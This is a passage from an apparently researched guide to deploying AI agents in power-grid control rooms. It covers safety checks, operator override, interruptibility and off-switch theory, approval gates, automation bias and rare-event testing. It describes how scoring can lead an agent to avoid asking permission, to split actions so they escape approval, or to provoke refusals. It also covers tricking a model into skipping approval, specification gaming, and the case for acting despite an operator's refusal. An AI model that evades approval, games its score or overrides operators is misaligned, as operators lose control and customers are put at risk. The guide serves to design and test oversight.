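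The formula that shortens the list can rank customers differently depending on the unit of power, because it adds priority-weighted load to a fixed bonus of 0.35 for critical customers. For example, take a 0.5 MW ordinary load with a priority weight of 1 and a 0.05 MW clinic with a weight of 3, neither of which opens a path to other customers. In megawatts, the ordinary load scores 0.20 and the clinic 0.41. In kilowatts, they score 200 and 60.35, so the ordinary load ranks ahead of the clinic. A designer can avoid this by dividing each term by its largest possible value before adding them.

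Chowdhury and Li also limit the number of actions, not the time they take. Repairing a line therefore counts the same as closing a switch, though a real crew may need hours for the repair. An agent tuned to this measure could choose a plan that has few actions but leaves people without power for longer.

*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) checks the information that agents exchange as well as their final actions. Its agents are a forecaster, a grid-voltage estimator, and a small language model that controls batteries and reduces renewable output. Before each 15-minute step, GridAnchor compares their messages with measurements and a simplified grid model. If something looks wrong, it replaces the suspect values and has the later agents try again. If the proposed action still looks wrong, it calculates the smallest change that would bring the voltages back within limits, with a margin for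 error.

Bahi and Masrur simulated 16 days on a rural grid with deliberately inserted errors. Without protection, roughly 100 voltage readings (0.07%) were out of bounds. One mistake in units raised the voltage to as much as 106.7% of nominal, although no meter was faulty and no agent reported an error. With GridAnchor there were no violations, and the system wasted 8.9% more renewable energy than an expert program that knew the true state of the grid.

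A filter that corrected every unsafe action without first looking for errors also prevented all violations, but it wasted about two-thirds more energy than the expert. Simpler error detectors with the same repair system nearly matched GridAnchor's results, so a utility could start with a basic physics check and a good repair method. GridAnchor also missed most outdated but internally consistent messages, so software has to check the time stamp on every message separately.

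### What a power-flow check cannot catch

A power-flow check tests only whether the grid can carry a plan, so a plan that shouldn't be used can still pass. Cutting power only to district C passes, as does rotating the outage among all three districts. A plan that disconnects an unregistered gas compressor also passes, because the power plant that gets its gas from the compressor will still be running at the moment of the calculation. The check also doesn't account for a repair crew on the line unless another system supplies that information.

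*Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (Jadhav and More, 2026) shows how designing a safety check can involve a choice about fairness. In the paper's simulated energy market, a language model sets price limits and subsidies every six hours, while separate software keeps the grid safe. This arrangement produced no grid violations, compared with 55 when the model had direct control. When trades would overload the grid, the software scales them all down by the same factor until they fit. This method is quick and looks neutral, but if a designer used it to cut demand, a 20% reduction might switch off a wealthy household's pool pump and a poor household's only heater.

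The remedy is a second check for rules that do not come from physics. It can calculate how many hours each feeder would be off, compare those hours with the adopted sharing rule, and search the plan for critical sites. Ordinary code should do this wherever the rule is precise enough. A second language model can help find omissions, but it may miss the same things as the first, so its approval should not count as an independent safeguard.

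### A template for the written specification

Officials and engineers should agree on one document before anyone trains a model or writes a prompt. Its most useful distinction is between limits on the agent's actions and limits on the grid's state. The agent can always obey a limit on its own actions by holding back. But it may be unable to keep the grid within a limit, so each limit on the grid's state also needs a recovery rule and a deadline.

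The entries below are examples for a city utility.

| Part | Example entries | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | Never close a breaker before the operator confirms that crews are clear. Never change a line limit. Never open a feeder that staff could not close without the agent. If a line is over its emergency limit, bring it back within 30 minutes of the first study that shows the problem. | A safety shield outside the agent |
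| Priorities | Safety of people and equipment, then preventing a collapse, then critical loads, then everyone else. | A strict order in the planning software |
| Trade-offs | Costs by customer type and length of outage; weight given to earlier outages; largest extra cut allowed for the sake of fairness. | The reward or cost formula, with units for every term |
| Permitted data | Grid measurements less than one minute old; feeder maps; number of medically dependent customers and their battery life. No names or payment histories. Text in logs and messages is information, never an instruction. | Access controls and time stamps |
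| No safe action | The agent follows the procedure below and alerts the operator immediately. | Fixed code, tested separately from the agent |

Each entry needs a test case with an expected result and an owner who can change the entry. For example, engineers could give the agent the three-district shortage and check that it produces the outage lengths officials agreed to. They should repeat the test with the data in different units and with a shorter time step, since either can change an agent's choices without changing its stated objective.

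"Do nothing" is a poor default when no safe action exists, because the grid may already be heading for a collapse. A workable procedure is:

1. Stop optimizing cost, and show the operator which limits conflict and how much time remains.
2. If the simulator has returned no answer, use the latest valid result only if it is recent and the network has not changed since. Otherwise, assume the most serious kind of limit applies, as MISO does.
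3. Among the available plans, find those that prevent a collapse, then choose the one that breaks the fewest lower-priority rules, in the order that officials set beforehand.
4. Prepare the commands and ask for approval. If nobody answers, follow the utility's rule for unanswered requests.
5. If the agent's data is out of date or its checks have stopped working, withdraw its proposals, keep the record of open feeders available, and leave control to the operator and the existing relays.

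The third step may still produce a plan that nobody would accept in normal conditions, such as one that imposes a longer outage on people who have already been without power. The agent should state which rule the plan breaks, and should not adjust the fairness score or the limit to make the plan appear to comply.

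## Keep the operator able to overrule the agent

An operator overrides the agent by refusing, changing or reversing something it does. A stop button lets the operator do this for one action at a time, but it doesn't affect what the agent learns from being stopped. If the score is badly designed, the agent can learn to give the operator fewer chances to press the button.

### How a score can punish asking

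Suppose the agent's score is minus the energy not served, in megawatt-hours. It has a plan that it expects to score −100 if it acts alone. If it asks first, there is a 30% chance that the operator refuses, after which the agent expects a slower remedy and a score of −300. Asking therefore scores

0.7 × (−100) + 0.3 × (−300) = −160

The agent gains 60 points by not asking the operator for permission. The operator may have a good reason to refuse, such as a repair crew on the line, but the score measures only energy.

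A hard limit can forbid the agent to act without approval, but the incentive remains, and the agent may find ways around the limit. It might split a large cut into pieces too small to need approval, or propose its plan two minutes before a deadline, when nobody has time to study it. A fixed penalty for not asking is also unreliable, because the loss from asking is

chance of refusal × (score if the plan runs − score after a refusal)

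The loss is 60 points if the chance of refusal is 30%, and 100 points if it is 50%. A penalty of 80 would be large enough in the first case but too small in the second.

It is better to change how a refusal affects the score.

| What the agent scores after a refusal | Expected score if it asks | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| The actual result, −300 | −160 | To avoid asking |
| The result its own plan would have had, −100 | −100 | Nothing either way, since acting alone also scores −100 |
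| Zero, because the designer leaves the period out | −70 | To ask, and to provoke refusals |

Leaving refused periods out of the score makes a refusal the best possible result for the agent. An agent could raise the refusal rate to 90%, and so score −10, by proposing plans that no operator would accept, especially when every real option was bad.

Scoring the refused plan as if it had run removes both incentives. In training, the program can copy the simulated grid at the moment of refusal, run the plan on the copy until the episode ends, and use that result. The simulation has to score refused plans by the same standard as accepted ones. If it gave a refused plan −80 when the plan would have scored −100, asking would score −94 and the agent would again have a slight reason to provoke refusals.

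If the agent scores the same whether it asks for approval or acts alone, it has no reason to ask. Even a small disadvantage to asking, such as making customers wait three minutes for the operator's reply, would make it favor acting alone. The designer therefore needs a hard limit that requires approval and is enforced outside the agent. The scoring rule keeps the agent from working against that limit.

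### Agents that learn as if nobody will interrupt them

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* uses a warehouse robot to show how interruptions can bias what an agent learns. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. A trip outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners care more about the boxes outside. Similarly, if operators often refuse feeder cuts, a dispatch agent might stop proposing them even when a cut is necessary.

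Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to behave as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behavior, not as an event in the world, and look for learning methods that ignore the change. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate Q of the future reward for each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate toward a target:

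- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next situation)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action actually taken next)

Here r is the reward and γ the discount factor. If an operator forces the next action, Sarsa includes the effect of being overruled in its value estimates, while Q-learning still uses the value of the best available action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, unless its update uses the action it would have chosen itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, summarizes the general idea as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

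The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action repeatedly in each. It also requires that, early in learning, pressing the button sometimes has no effect, so that the agent can find out what would have happened. No utility could allow that on a live grid, so the agent has to learn this way in a simulator, where the guarantee still holds only in the long run.

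Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether the result extends to policy search, which adjusts a whole control policy directly. PNNL's load-shedding agent learns this way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) lists policy-gradient methods among those that are not safely interruptible without modification.

Leike and colleagues also built a small test of the problem. A simulated agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step, for up to 100 steps. Its path crosses a square where it has a 50% chance of being held until the episode ends. The agent can expect a higher score if it takes a detour to a button that disables the interruption. The researchers judge an agent's safety using only uninterrupted episodes, but they warn that training an agent on this measure could bias it. Orseau and Armstrong similarly warn about deleting interrupted periods from the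 training data, the mistake that led to the score of −70.

The main objection to this approach is that an agent that ignores refusals cannot learn from them. If operators refuse ten plans because each would cut off a pumping station missing from the critical-load list, the agent will propose an eleventh with the same fault. Engineers therefore need to read the refusals and correct the list or the objective themselves.

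### Agents that treat a refusal as information

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to benefit a person but is unsure what that person wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for an answer. Because it is unsure, it treats a refusal as evidence that its plan was bad.

Suppose a dispatch agent estimates that its plan has a 70% chance of saving 100 MWh and a 30% chance of losing 200 MWh. If it acts alone, it saves 10 MWh on average. If it first asks an operator who always knows which case applies, it saves 70 MWh on average, because the operator blocks every bad plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the agent never does worse by asking a perfectly rational person, and that it does better whenever it is unsure whether the plan would help or harm.

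Real operators make mistakes. If the operator judges the plan correctly with probability p, asking saves

0.7 × p × 100 − 0.3 × (1 − p) × 200 = 130p − 60

This is more than 10 MWh if p is above 54%. But if the agent is 95% confident in its plan, acting alone saves 85 MWh and asking saves 105p − 10 MWh, so asking is better only if the operator is right more than 90% of the time. An overconfident agent would therefore have little reason to ask. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that when people are not fully rational, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes an agent less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

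Several of the theory's assumptions are doubtful in a control room. Its model of human error assumes that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, but operators in an emergency may make them mostly when the stakes are high. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* gives 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, as an example of an alarm flood.

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files and knows which version of the operating system the code suits, but only the user knows which version is running. The assistant scores 1 point on average if it always asks before running the code, and 1.75 if it asks only about the newer code and runs the older, less risky code without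 asking. Even a perfectly rational user would therefore do better with an assistant that sometimes acts alone. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information can make the best agent ask less often. A dispatch agent will have read thousands of measurements that the operator has not, so the same reasoning could lead it to act alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another weakness. If the agent can learn what people want from some other source, it may prefer to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as an obstacle to an agent whatever its goal. It calls work of this kind the strongest reply to its argument but lists the same conditions.

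*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent separate safety values, so the off switch doesn't depend on the agent's doubts about its task. It also penalizes any move that permanently removes future options, and it defines a working off switch as one that leaves the system shut down whenever the agent waits and the person answers "off". This approach suits dispatch better than relying on the agent's doubts, because a strict priority order can place the safety values above everything the agent might gain. The safety shield can also test the stop signal regularly and block new actions if the test fails.

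### Do operators notice a bad plan?

The power to refuse is useful only if operators refuse the right plans. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it, can prevent that. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the shares were 82.3% and 45.5%.

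An operator who has approved a week of good plans is in a similar position to a radiologist after the first 10 images. The percentages may not carry over, since no utility would keep an agent that was wrong 30% of the time. Other research is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and several of the studies that found it used online workers with little reason to check the advice. But the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, so a utility should not assume that experience will protect its operators.

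Adding a second operator may not help much. According to *Check the box!*, a flight-simulator experiment found crews just as prone to automation bias as individuals. People did better when they were responsible for the decision's accuracy, or when instructors had taught them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system. A utility could adopt both measures, and could plant wrong proposals in its drills to measure how many its operators catch.

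Good advice makes people faster. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 people handled faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with AI support and some without. The support reduced perceived workload and improved awareness of the plant's condition. The paper also describes a nuclear study in which 32 graduate students made 25% fewer errors and decided 25% faster with software that identified the right procedure. Saving that much time would be valuable in a 30-minute emergency, as long as the advice was right.

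Researchers disagree about whether more automation makes people perform worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarize their earlier analysis of 18 studies, which found that more automation improved routine work and reduced workload, but that people performed worse when it failed and knew less about the state of the system. Few of those studies used real operators in realistic conditions. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested experts in a full nuclear control-room simulator and found no such trade-off.

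Wickens and colleagues object that the failure in that test was in a plant valve, not in the software guiding the operators. The study also had only eight crews per condition, and the operators' own ratings did suggest a trade-off. The objection about the valve is convincing, because coping with a broken valve while the software works is a different task from coping without the software. The question is still open for control rooms, so a utility's drills without the agent should include some in which the agent fails halfway through an emergency.

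Loss of skill is harder to study. The analysis of 18 studies covers performance, awareness and workload during an experiment, so it cannot show how quickly operators forget a procedure they have not used for three years. A utility can measure this by comparing the same operators' results from one drill to the next.

### Warning the operator in time

An operator can take over only if the agent signals trouble early enough. The 2021 L2RPN competition included such warnings in its scoring. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes how agents ran part of a 118-node grid through 24 simulated weeks. An agent that predicted it would fail could send an alarm naming one of three areas. Each alarm used one unit of an "attention budget", which held at most three units and refilled at 1.5 units a day.

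If the grid collapsed, an alarm counted only if the agent had sent it between 10 and 60 minutes earlier. The organizers thought an operator would ideally have 35 minutes to study the problem, and that 10 minutes was too short. The published scores for these alarms fit the formula

100 × (1 − ((m − 35) ÷ 25)²) × a

where m is the number of minutes of warning, and a is 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. (The formula in the paper has no square, but the scores match only with it. Officials who review a scoring rule should therefore also check what the code computes.) Surviving the week earned 100 points, and a collapse without a valid alarm cost 200. The alarm score counted for 30% of the total and the cost of running the grid for 70%.

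The winning agent kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks and gave a valid warning before five of its eight collapses. Judging by its scores, it identified the right area in only one of those five warnings. Its warnings before the other three collapses came too late. In one week the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the collapse and had no budget left for another. A real agent should never have to ration warnings that the grid may collapse, although a budget is a sensible way to prevent constant alarms.

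Marot and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules on two other agents. One rule sent an alarm when a line was out of service and another line was overloaded. Adding simulations of further line failures raised the number of valid warnings in 24 scenarios from 14 to 21 for an agent that never acted, but only from 10 to 13 for an agent that searched for remedies. The more capable agent solved the easy problems, so its remaining failures were harder to foresee. A utility that upgrades its agent should therefore retest the warnings, even if the new version fails less often.

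The organizers saw no sign that agents deliberately let the grid collapse after sending an alarm, and doing so would have gained them nothing. But no operators took part, and an alarm brought no help. The competition therefore tested only whether an agent could predict its own failure, and it left open whether a person could have prevented that failure.

### Offering several plans

An operator who sees only one plan can do little but accept or reject it. GridOptions, one of the first AI decision tools in a grid control room, instead offers several different plans for relieving overloaded lines, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025).

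The same approach could work for load shedding. Take again the two districts with shift factors of 0.5 and 0.1, and suppose the line needs its 100 MW of relief within 20 minutes. The agent could show:

| Plan | Load to cut | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cut only the first district | 200 MW | The district also lost power last month |
| Get half the relief from each district | 600 MW | Three times as much load goes off |
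| Search for ten more minutes | None yet | Only ten minutes remain to carry out a cut |

Whoever selects the plans shown to the operator can still influence the choice, for example by placing a favorite beside two obviously bad alternatives. Ordinary software should therefore select them by a published rule, such as showing the plan that cuts the least load and the one that spreads the cuts most evenly. The operator should also be able to enter a different plan and have the agent simulate it. An operator with only a few minutes to decide can probably compare no more than two or three plans.

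### An approval gate outside the model

Software can enforce the requirement for operator approval. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, September 2026) describes a control-room assistant that connects a language model to a simulation of the Greek transmission grid. The model can request only nine listed tools. A separate layer checks each request, limits the number of steps, and blocks any action with side effects until an operator approves it. The layer also fills in the numbers in the model's answers from calculated results.

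Each approval uses a token, a one-time code tied to the user, the session, the tool and its exact inputs. An operator who approves one action therefore cannot accidentally approve a different one, and the model cannot reuse an approval. The token expires after 300 seconds by default.

Mylonas and colleagues tested the system on 118 tasks, including attempts to trick the model into skipping approval. The layer's rules held in all 1,416 runs with four language models, and the checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request. When they removed the layer, one of the models carried out the action without authorization in all 45 runs that required approval. This result is partly by design, since the layer was what held the actions back, but it is still a good reason not to rely on the model to wait for approval.

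The study required approval for a simulation of line outages and two forecasts, so it did not test switching or load shedding. No operators took part, and a test program approved the proposals automatically. In three of 60 ordinary approval runs, the model proposed to study one line when the task specified two, and an inattentive operator could have approved the mistake. In 11 of 310 analysis runs, it chose the wrong tool or inputs, such as solar output instead of wind, so its answer gave a genuine figure for the wrong question. Mylonas and colleagues plan a study to measure whether operators notice such errors.

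### Rules for override, silence and handover

The written specification should settle these rules before the agent goes into service. The times are suggestions that a utility should test in drills.

| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may override | Any certified operator on duty for the area, without a second person's consent. The reliability coordinator acts through that operator. |
| Stop | The gate blocks new commands within one second. The agent does not reverse earlier actions unless the operator asks. |
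| Approval | It covers only the exact commands on the screen. It expires after 60 seconds, or immediately if a line or generator disconnects. |
| No answer | The system sounds an alarm after 30 seconds, calls a second operator after 60 and contacts the reliability coordinator after 120. |
| Lost contact with the operator | After five seconds without a signal from the operator's console, the agent starts nothing new. |
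| Lost contact with a substation | The agent marks the breaker's position as unknown and does not repeat the command. |

Stopping the agent should be easier than starting it, but stopping partway through a switching sequence can do harm. Each approved sequence should therefore mark the points where it is safe to stop. Pressing the stop button once would halt the agent at the next safe point, and pressing it again would halt the agent immediately. Automatically reversing the steps already taken would be even riskier than stopping partway, because it could close a breaker onto a line where a crew is working.

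If the operator doesn't answer, what the agent does should depend on the action. Redispatch can continue on the last approved schedule. For load shedding, the agent should ask early for conditional approval. In New Orleans, an operator could have approved a list of feeders at 4:05, to be cut at 4:20 if nobody had found an alternative. The operator could cancel the approval at any time, and the agent would not need another answer at 4:20. Without such an approval, the agent should leave the load connected and keep calling for help, while the relays remain as the last defense.

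When contact with the control room fails, batteries and generators can follow their approved schedule until it ends. Rotating outages are harder to manage because customers who are already without power would stay without it. Staff should restore their power by hand, using the record kept outside the agent. Manual restoration may have to continue for some time, since the goal in Kroposki's plans for future control rooms is to have a backup center working within hours.

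To hand back control, the agent should cancel unsent commands and show the operator which feeders are open and since when, which limits are closest to being exceeded, which settings are temporary, and the latest time shedding load would still work. The operator then confirms the takeover. If less than ten minutes remain, the agent should also provide a plan ready to approve, because the L2RPN organizers estimate that this leaves no time for a new study. The agent should regain its authority only when an operator grants it, not when a timer runs out.

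The log should record the inputs and model version behind each proposal, the plans shown on the screen, the operator's answer, how long the operator took to give it, and the eventual result. Mylonas and colleagues also log blocked requests and expired approvals, which would reveal an agent that keeps trying something forbidden. Operators could give the reason for a refusal with one tap and add details after the emergency. Engineers can then simulate the refused plan and compare the result with what happened.

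When operators refuse a smaller share of the agent's plans, the plans may have improved, or the operators may have stopped checking them. The second explanation is more likely if operators also catch fewer of the errors planted in drills.

### When the operator is wrong and the agent is right

Sooner or later, an operator will refuse a cut that the grid needs. In 2003, operators cut nothing while there was still time to prevent the wider blackout. There is a serious case for letting the agent act despite a refusal. In the earlier example, shedding 500 MW was worthwhile if the risk of collapse exceeded 1.25%, so the agent could be right to act even when collapse was unlikely. *The Veto Variable* cites a result by Milli and colleagues that when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can do better than one that obeys their literal instructions.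 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a toddler as its only passenger, which should not offer the child an off switch.

An operator, however, may know something the agent does not, such as what a crew has just reported by telephone. The one in 80 threshold would also permit up to 79 unnecessary cuts for each collapse prevented. An agent with a faulty grid model could make such cuts day after day, and the operators could not stop it. The rule would also give the most freedom to the most overconfident agent, because a more careful one would accept an operator's refusal more often.

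Conversely, an operator may order a cut that the agent considers unnecessary, as could have happened in New Orleans. The agent should state its objection once, with its evidence, and then comply, because arguing uses up the time needed to choose feeders carefully.

If the operator explicitly refuses a cut, the agent should not make it. The agent should send the disagreement to the reliability coordinator, who can order the cut, and it should warn the operator again if the evidence changes. In some emergencies this will take too long, and customers will lose power in a collapse that the agent could have prevented. If officials consider that risk unacceptable, they should use a remedial action scheme with a fixed trigger that operators know about beforehand.

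## Test the agent on events that almost never happen

Real emergencies are too rare to show how often an agent fails, so a utility needs to simulate far more of them than most published tests of grid agents have.

Testers also have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. For an agent that can shed load, a run should count as failed if the grid collapses when another course of action would have saved it, if the agent breaks a hard limit or acts after a refusal, or if customers stay disconnected when the grid could supply them. The last condition means that a run has to continue until every customer has power again.

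### How much a clean record proves

If an agent fails in a fraction p of emergencies, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n,

95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the utility can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails in less than 0.1% of such emergencies. One failure in those runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

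Published tests are much smaller. In Malik's study of shielding, the best agent survived all 20 episodes with a forced outage, but that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* reports that GridDebugAgent was tested on 39 scenarios, three of which were normal grids with nothing to repair. Even a perfect score on 39 randomly drawn emergencies would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 7.4%.

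Live emergencies are too rare to provide enough tests. A utility that has ten a year would need 300 years to collect 3,000. A 0.1% failure rate still matters, because although that utility would average only one failure a century, 100 similar utilities using the same agent would average one a year between them.

### Why past emergencies are not enough

Replaying recorded emergencies is an obvious first test, but the record is short. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, found that the average size of blackouts varies greatly from year to year, and that large blackouts carry more risk than medium ones. Ten years of data without a large blackout therefore provide little information about the blackouts that carry the most risk.

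The next large blackout will also differ from the last. Bell (2020), in *Elicitation of Structured Expert Judgement*, notes that major failures share features such as cascading outages but follow a different path each time. Dobson (2007) explains that engineers have already dealt with most of the failures they could anticipate, which leaves a huge number of rare combinations in which each failure depends on earlier ones. Bell finds the probability of a major failure so hard to calculate from models that he turns to structured expert judgment instead.

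Simulation can supply thousands of new emergencies, but they are seldom independent. Suppose engineers take 30 recorded days and make 100 variations of each by changing the demand slightly. A standard estimate of how many independent runs these are worth is

effective runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of variations per day and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same day. If ρ is only 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth about 275, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. If the choice of day completely determines the outcome, they are worth 30 and the bound is about 10%.

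The simulated runs may also not be representative of real emergencies. If voltage collapse accounts for 2% of real emergencies and the simulator cannot reproduce it, an agent that fails in every voltage collapse will fail in at least 2% of real emergencies, no matter how many simulated runs it completes without failing.

If engineers fix the agent after a failure and run the same scenarios again, a clean result shows that the fix works on those scenarios, but it no longer supports a bound on the failure rate. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) addresses this problem by making the program that generates the test cases public while the organizer keeps the random seed secret. Developers then know what kinds of cases to expect without knowing the cases themselves.

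### Searching for failures

One way to find failures faster is to remove several pieces of equipment at once, but the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2016) studies a provincial grid in China with 1,792 lines and transformers. These form 1.6 million pairs and nearly a billion groups of three. Simulating all the groups of three would take 30 years at one second each. *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry* (2014) adds that each combination that could trigger a large cascade is very improbable, so testers have to observe several to estimate the risk.

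Testers therefore need a rule for choosing combinations. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for choosing up to 80 of the 1,035 pairs of lines in a 39-node grid. Choosing the pairs that carried the most power before the failure found about half of the 20 worst cases. Random choice found 8%, and choosing lines that met at well-connected nodes found none. Testers should also include equipment that a single event could disable together, like the wind farm and gas plant in Britain in 2019, even if it is lightly loaded.

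Another approach is to train a second program, an adversarial opponent, to choose the outages. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) describes such an opponent for the L2RPN simulator. The opponent earns more reward when the grid agent earns less, and it learns to disconnect vital lines. The researchers then train the grid agent against it. In *Resilient Power System Operation with Reinforcement Learning*, Wei (2025) designed an opponent that also receives the agent's planned dispatch before it selects the outages.

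*Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peter and Korkali, 2024) tested a learned agent against an opponent on a 14-node grid with 25% more load than usual. Each run began with one to five lines out of service, and the opponent could disconnect more at every step. The table shows how many of 100 steps the grid survived on average.

| Lines out at the start | With the agent | With no action |
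|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.10 | 70.20 |
| 2 | 98.97 | 37.45 |
| 3 | 99.05 | 15.28 |
| 4 | 99.13 | 4.56 |
| 5 | 99.11 | 0.93 |

These are good results, although doing nothing is a weak baseline. Oddly, the agent's lowest average is for the mildest starting condition. The grid has 20 lines, so if each was the starting outage once, the runs in the first row lost 98 steps in total. A single run that collapsed after two steps would account for all of them. If that is what happened, a utility would need to know which line was out, and the average doesn't show that.

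Peter and Korkali also found a case of specification gaming. When they trained the agent to minimize cascading failures, it often let one catastrophic failure end the run before smaller failures could add up.

An opponent finds bad cases regardless of how likely they are. If it can disconnect any five lines, some of the failures it finds may never occur in practice, and the number it finds doesn't measure the failure rate. An agent may also learn the attack patterns of the opponent it trained against, so testers should use a different opponent for the final test.

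Adaptive stress testing is a way to find unlikely failures. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a search program that controls the disturbances in a simulator and is rewarded based on how probable they are and whether the system fails. Suppose an agent fails if a line trips (a 1 in 1,000 chance) and a breaker then sticks (1 in 100), and also if three particular generators fail independently (1 in 100 each). The first path has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening and the second 1 in a million, so the search should settle on the line and the breaker. Engineers can then fix the more likely problem first.

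*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes using the method to find the most likely near-collisions involving a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. The method needs no access to the system's inner workings, so it would suit an agent built on a vendor's language model. Lee also describes a version that looks for disturbances in which one system fails but another doesn't. After an update, a utility could use this version to find emergencies that only the new agent handles badly.

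### Estimating how rare a failure is

Finding a failure is easier than estimating its probability. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2013), in *How Many Occurrences of Rare Blackout Events Are Needed*, calculated that testers must observe an event 11 times to estimate its probability within a factor of two at 95% confidence. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 emergencies, they would need to run about 110,000 plain simulations.

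Importance sampling reduces the number by making failures more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. Each run counts with a weight:

weight = real probability of the run ÷ its probability in the simulator

If a line fails in 1% of real emergencies but the testers make it fail in 10% of test runs, each run with a failure counts as 0.1 of a run. Each run without one counts as 0.99 ÷ 0.9 = 1.1 runs.

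Guo and colleagues applied importance sampling to cascading outages by raising the chance that each piece of equipment fails at each stage. On a 300-node test grid, 50,000 plain simulations produced no blackout above 1,000 MW, but 2,000 simulations with importance sampling included blackouts of up to 1,400 MW, with a probability of nearly 1 in 100 million. On the Chinese provincial grid, 2,000 plain simulations produced no blackout of 4,000 MW or more, but 2,000 with importance sampling gave estimates for blackouts of up to 6,000 MW.

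Distorting the probabilities more can make some estimates worse. When Guo and colleagues doubled the failure probabilities, they found blackouts of more than 2,000 MW but estimated the probability of small ones less accurately. They put the probability of the largest blackouts near 10⁻¹⁶. This figure is best read as a property of their model, because a cause the model leaves out, such as a software fault or an attack, is almost certainly more likely to black out the same area.

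Splitting avoids the need to choose new probabilities, an advantage that *Short-Term Reliability Evaluation of Generating Systems Using Fixed-Effort Generalized Splitting* (2020) emphasizes. It reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare steps:

1. The testers choose a danger score, such as how close the grid comes to collapse, and run 1,000 random emergencies with the agent in control.
2. They keep the 100 most dangerous runs. The lowest score among these becomes the first threshold.
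3. They make random changes to the saved runs until they have 1,000 emergencies that all pass the threshold.
4. They repeat the second and third steps with higher thresholds. In this example, the fourth threshold is failure itself.

If a tenth of the runs pass each stage, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The relative error is the typical size of the estimate's random error as a share of the true value. If the runs were independent, it would be

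√(4 × (1 − 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 1,000)) = √0.036 ≈ 19%

To get the same precision, plain simulation would need

(1 − 0.0001) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.036) ≈ 278,000 runs

instead of about 4,000. The difference is especially important for slow agents. The language-model system that Chowdhury and Li tested for restoring supply took 26 minutes per scenario. With 100 copies running at once, 4,000 scenarios would take 17 hours and 278,000 would take 50 days.

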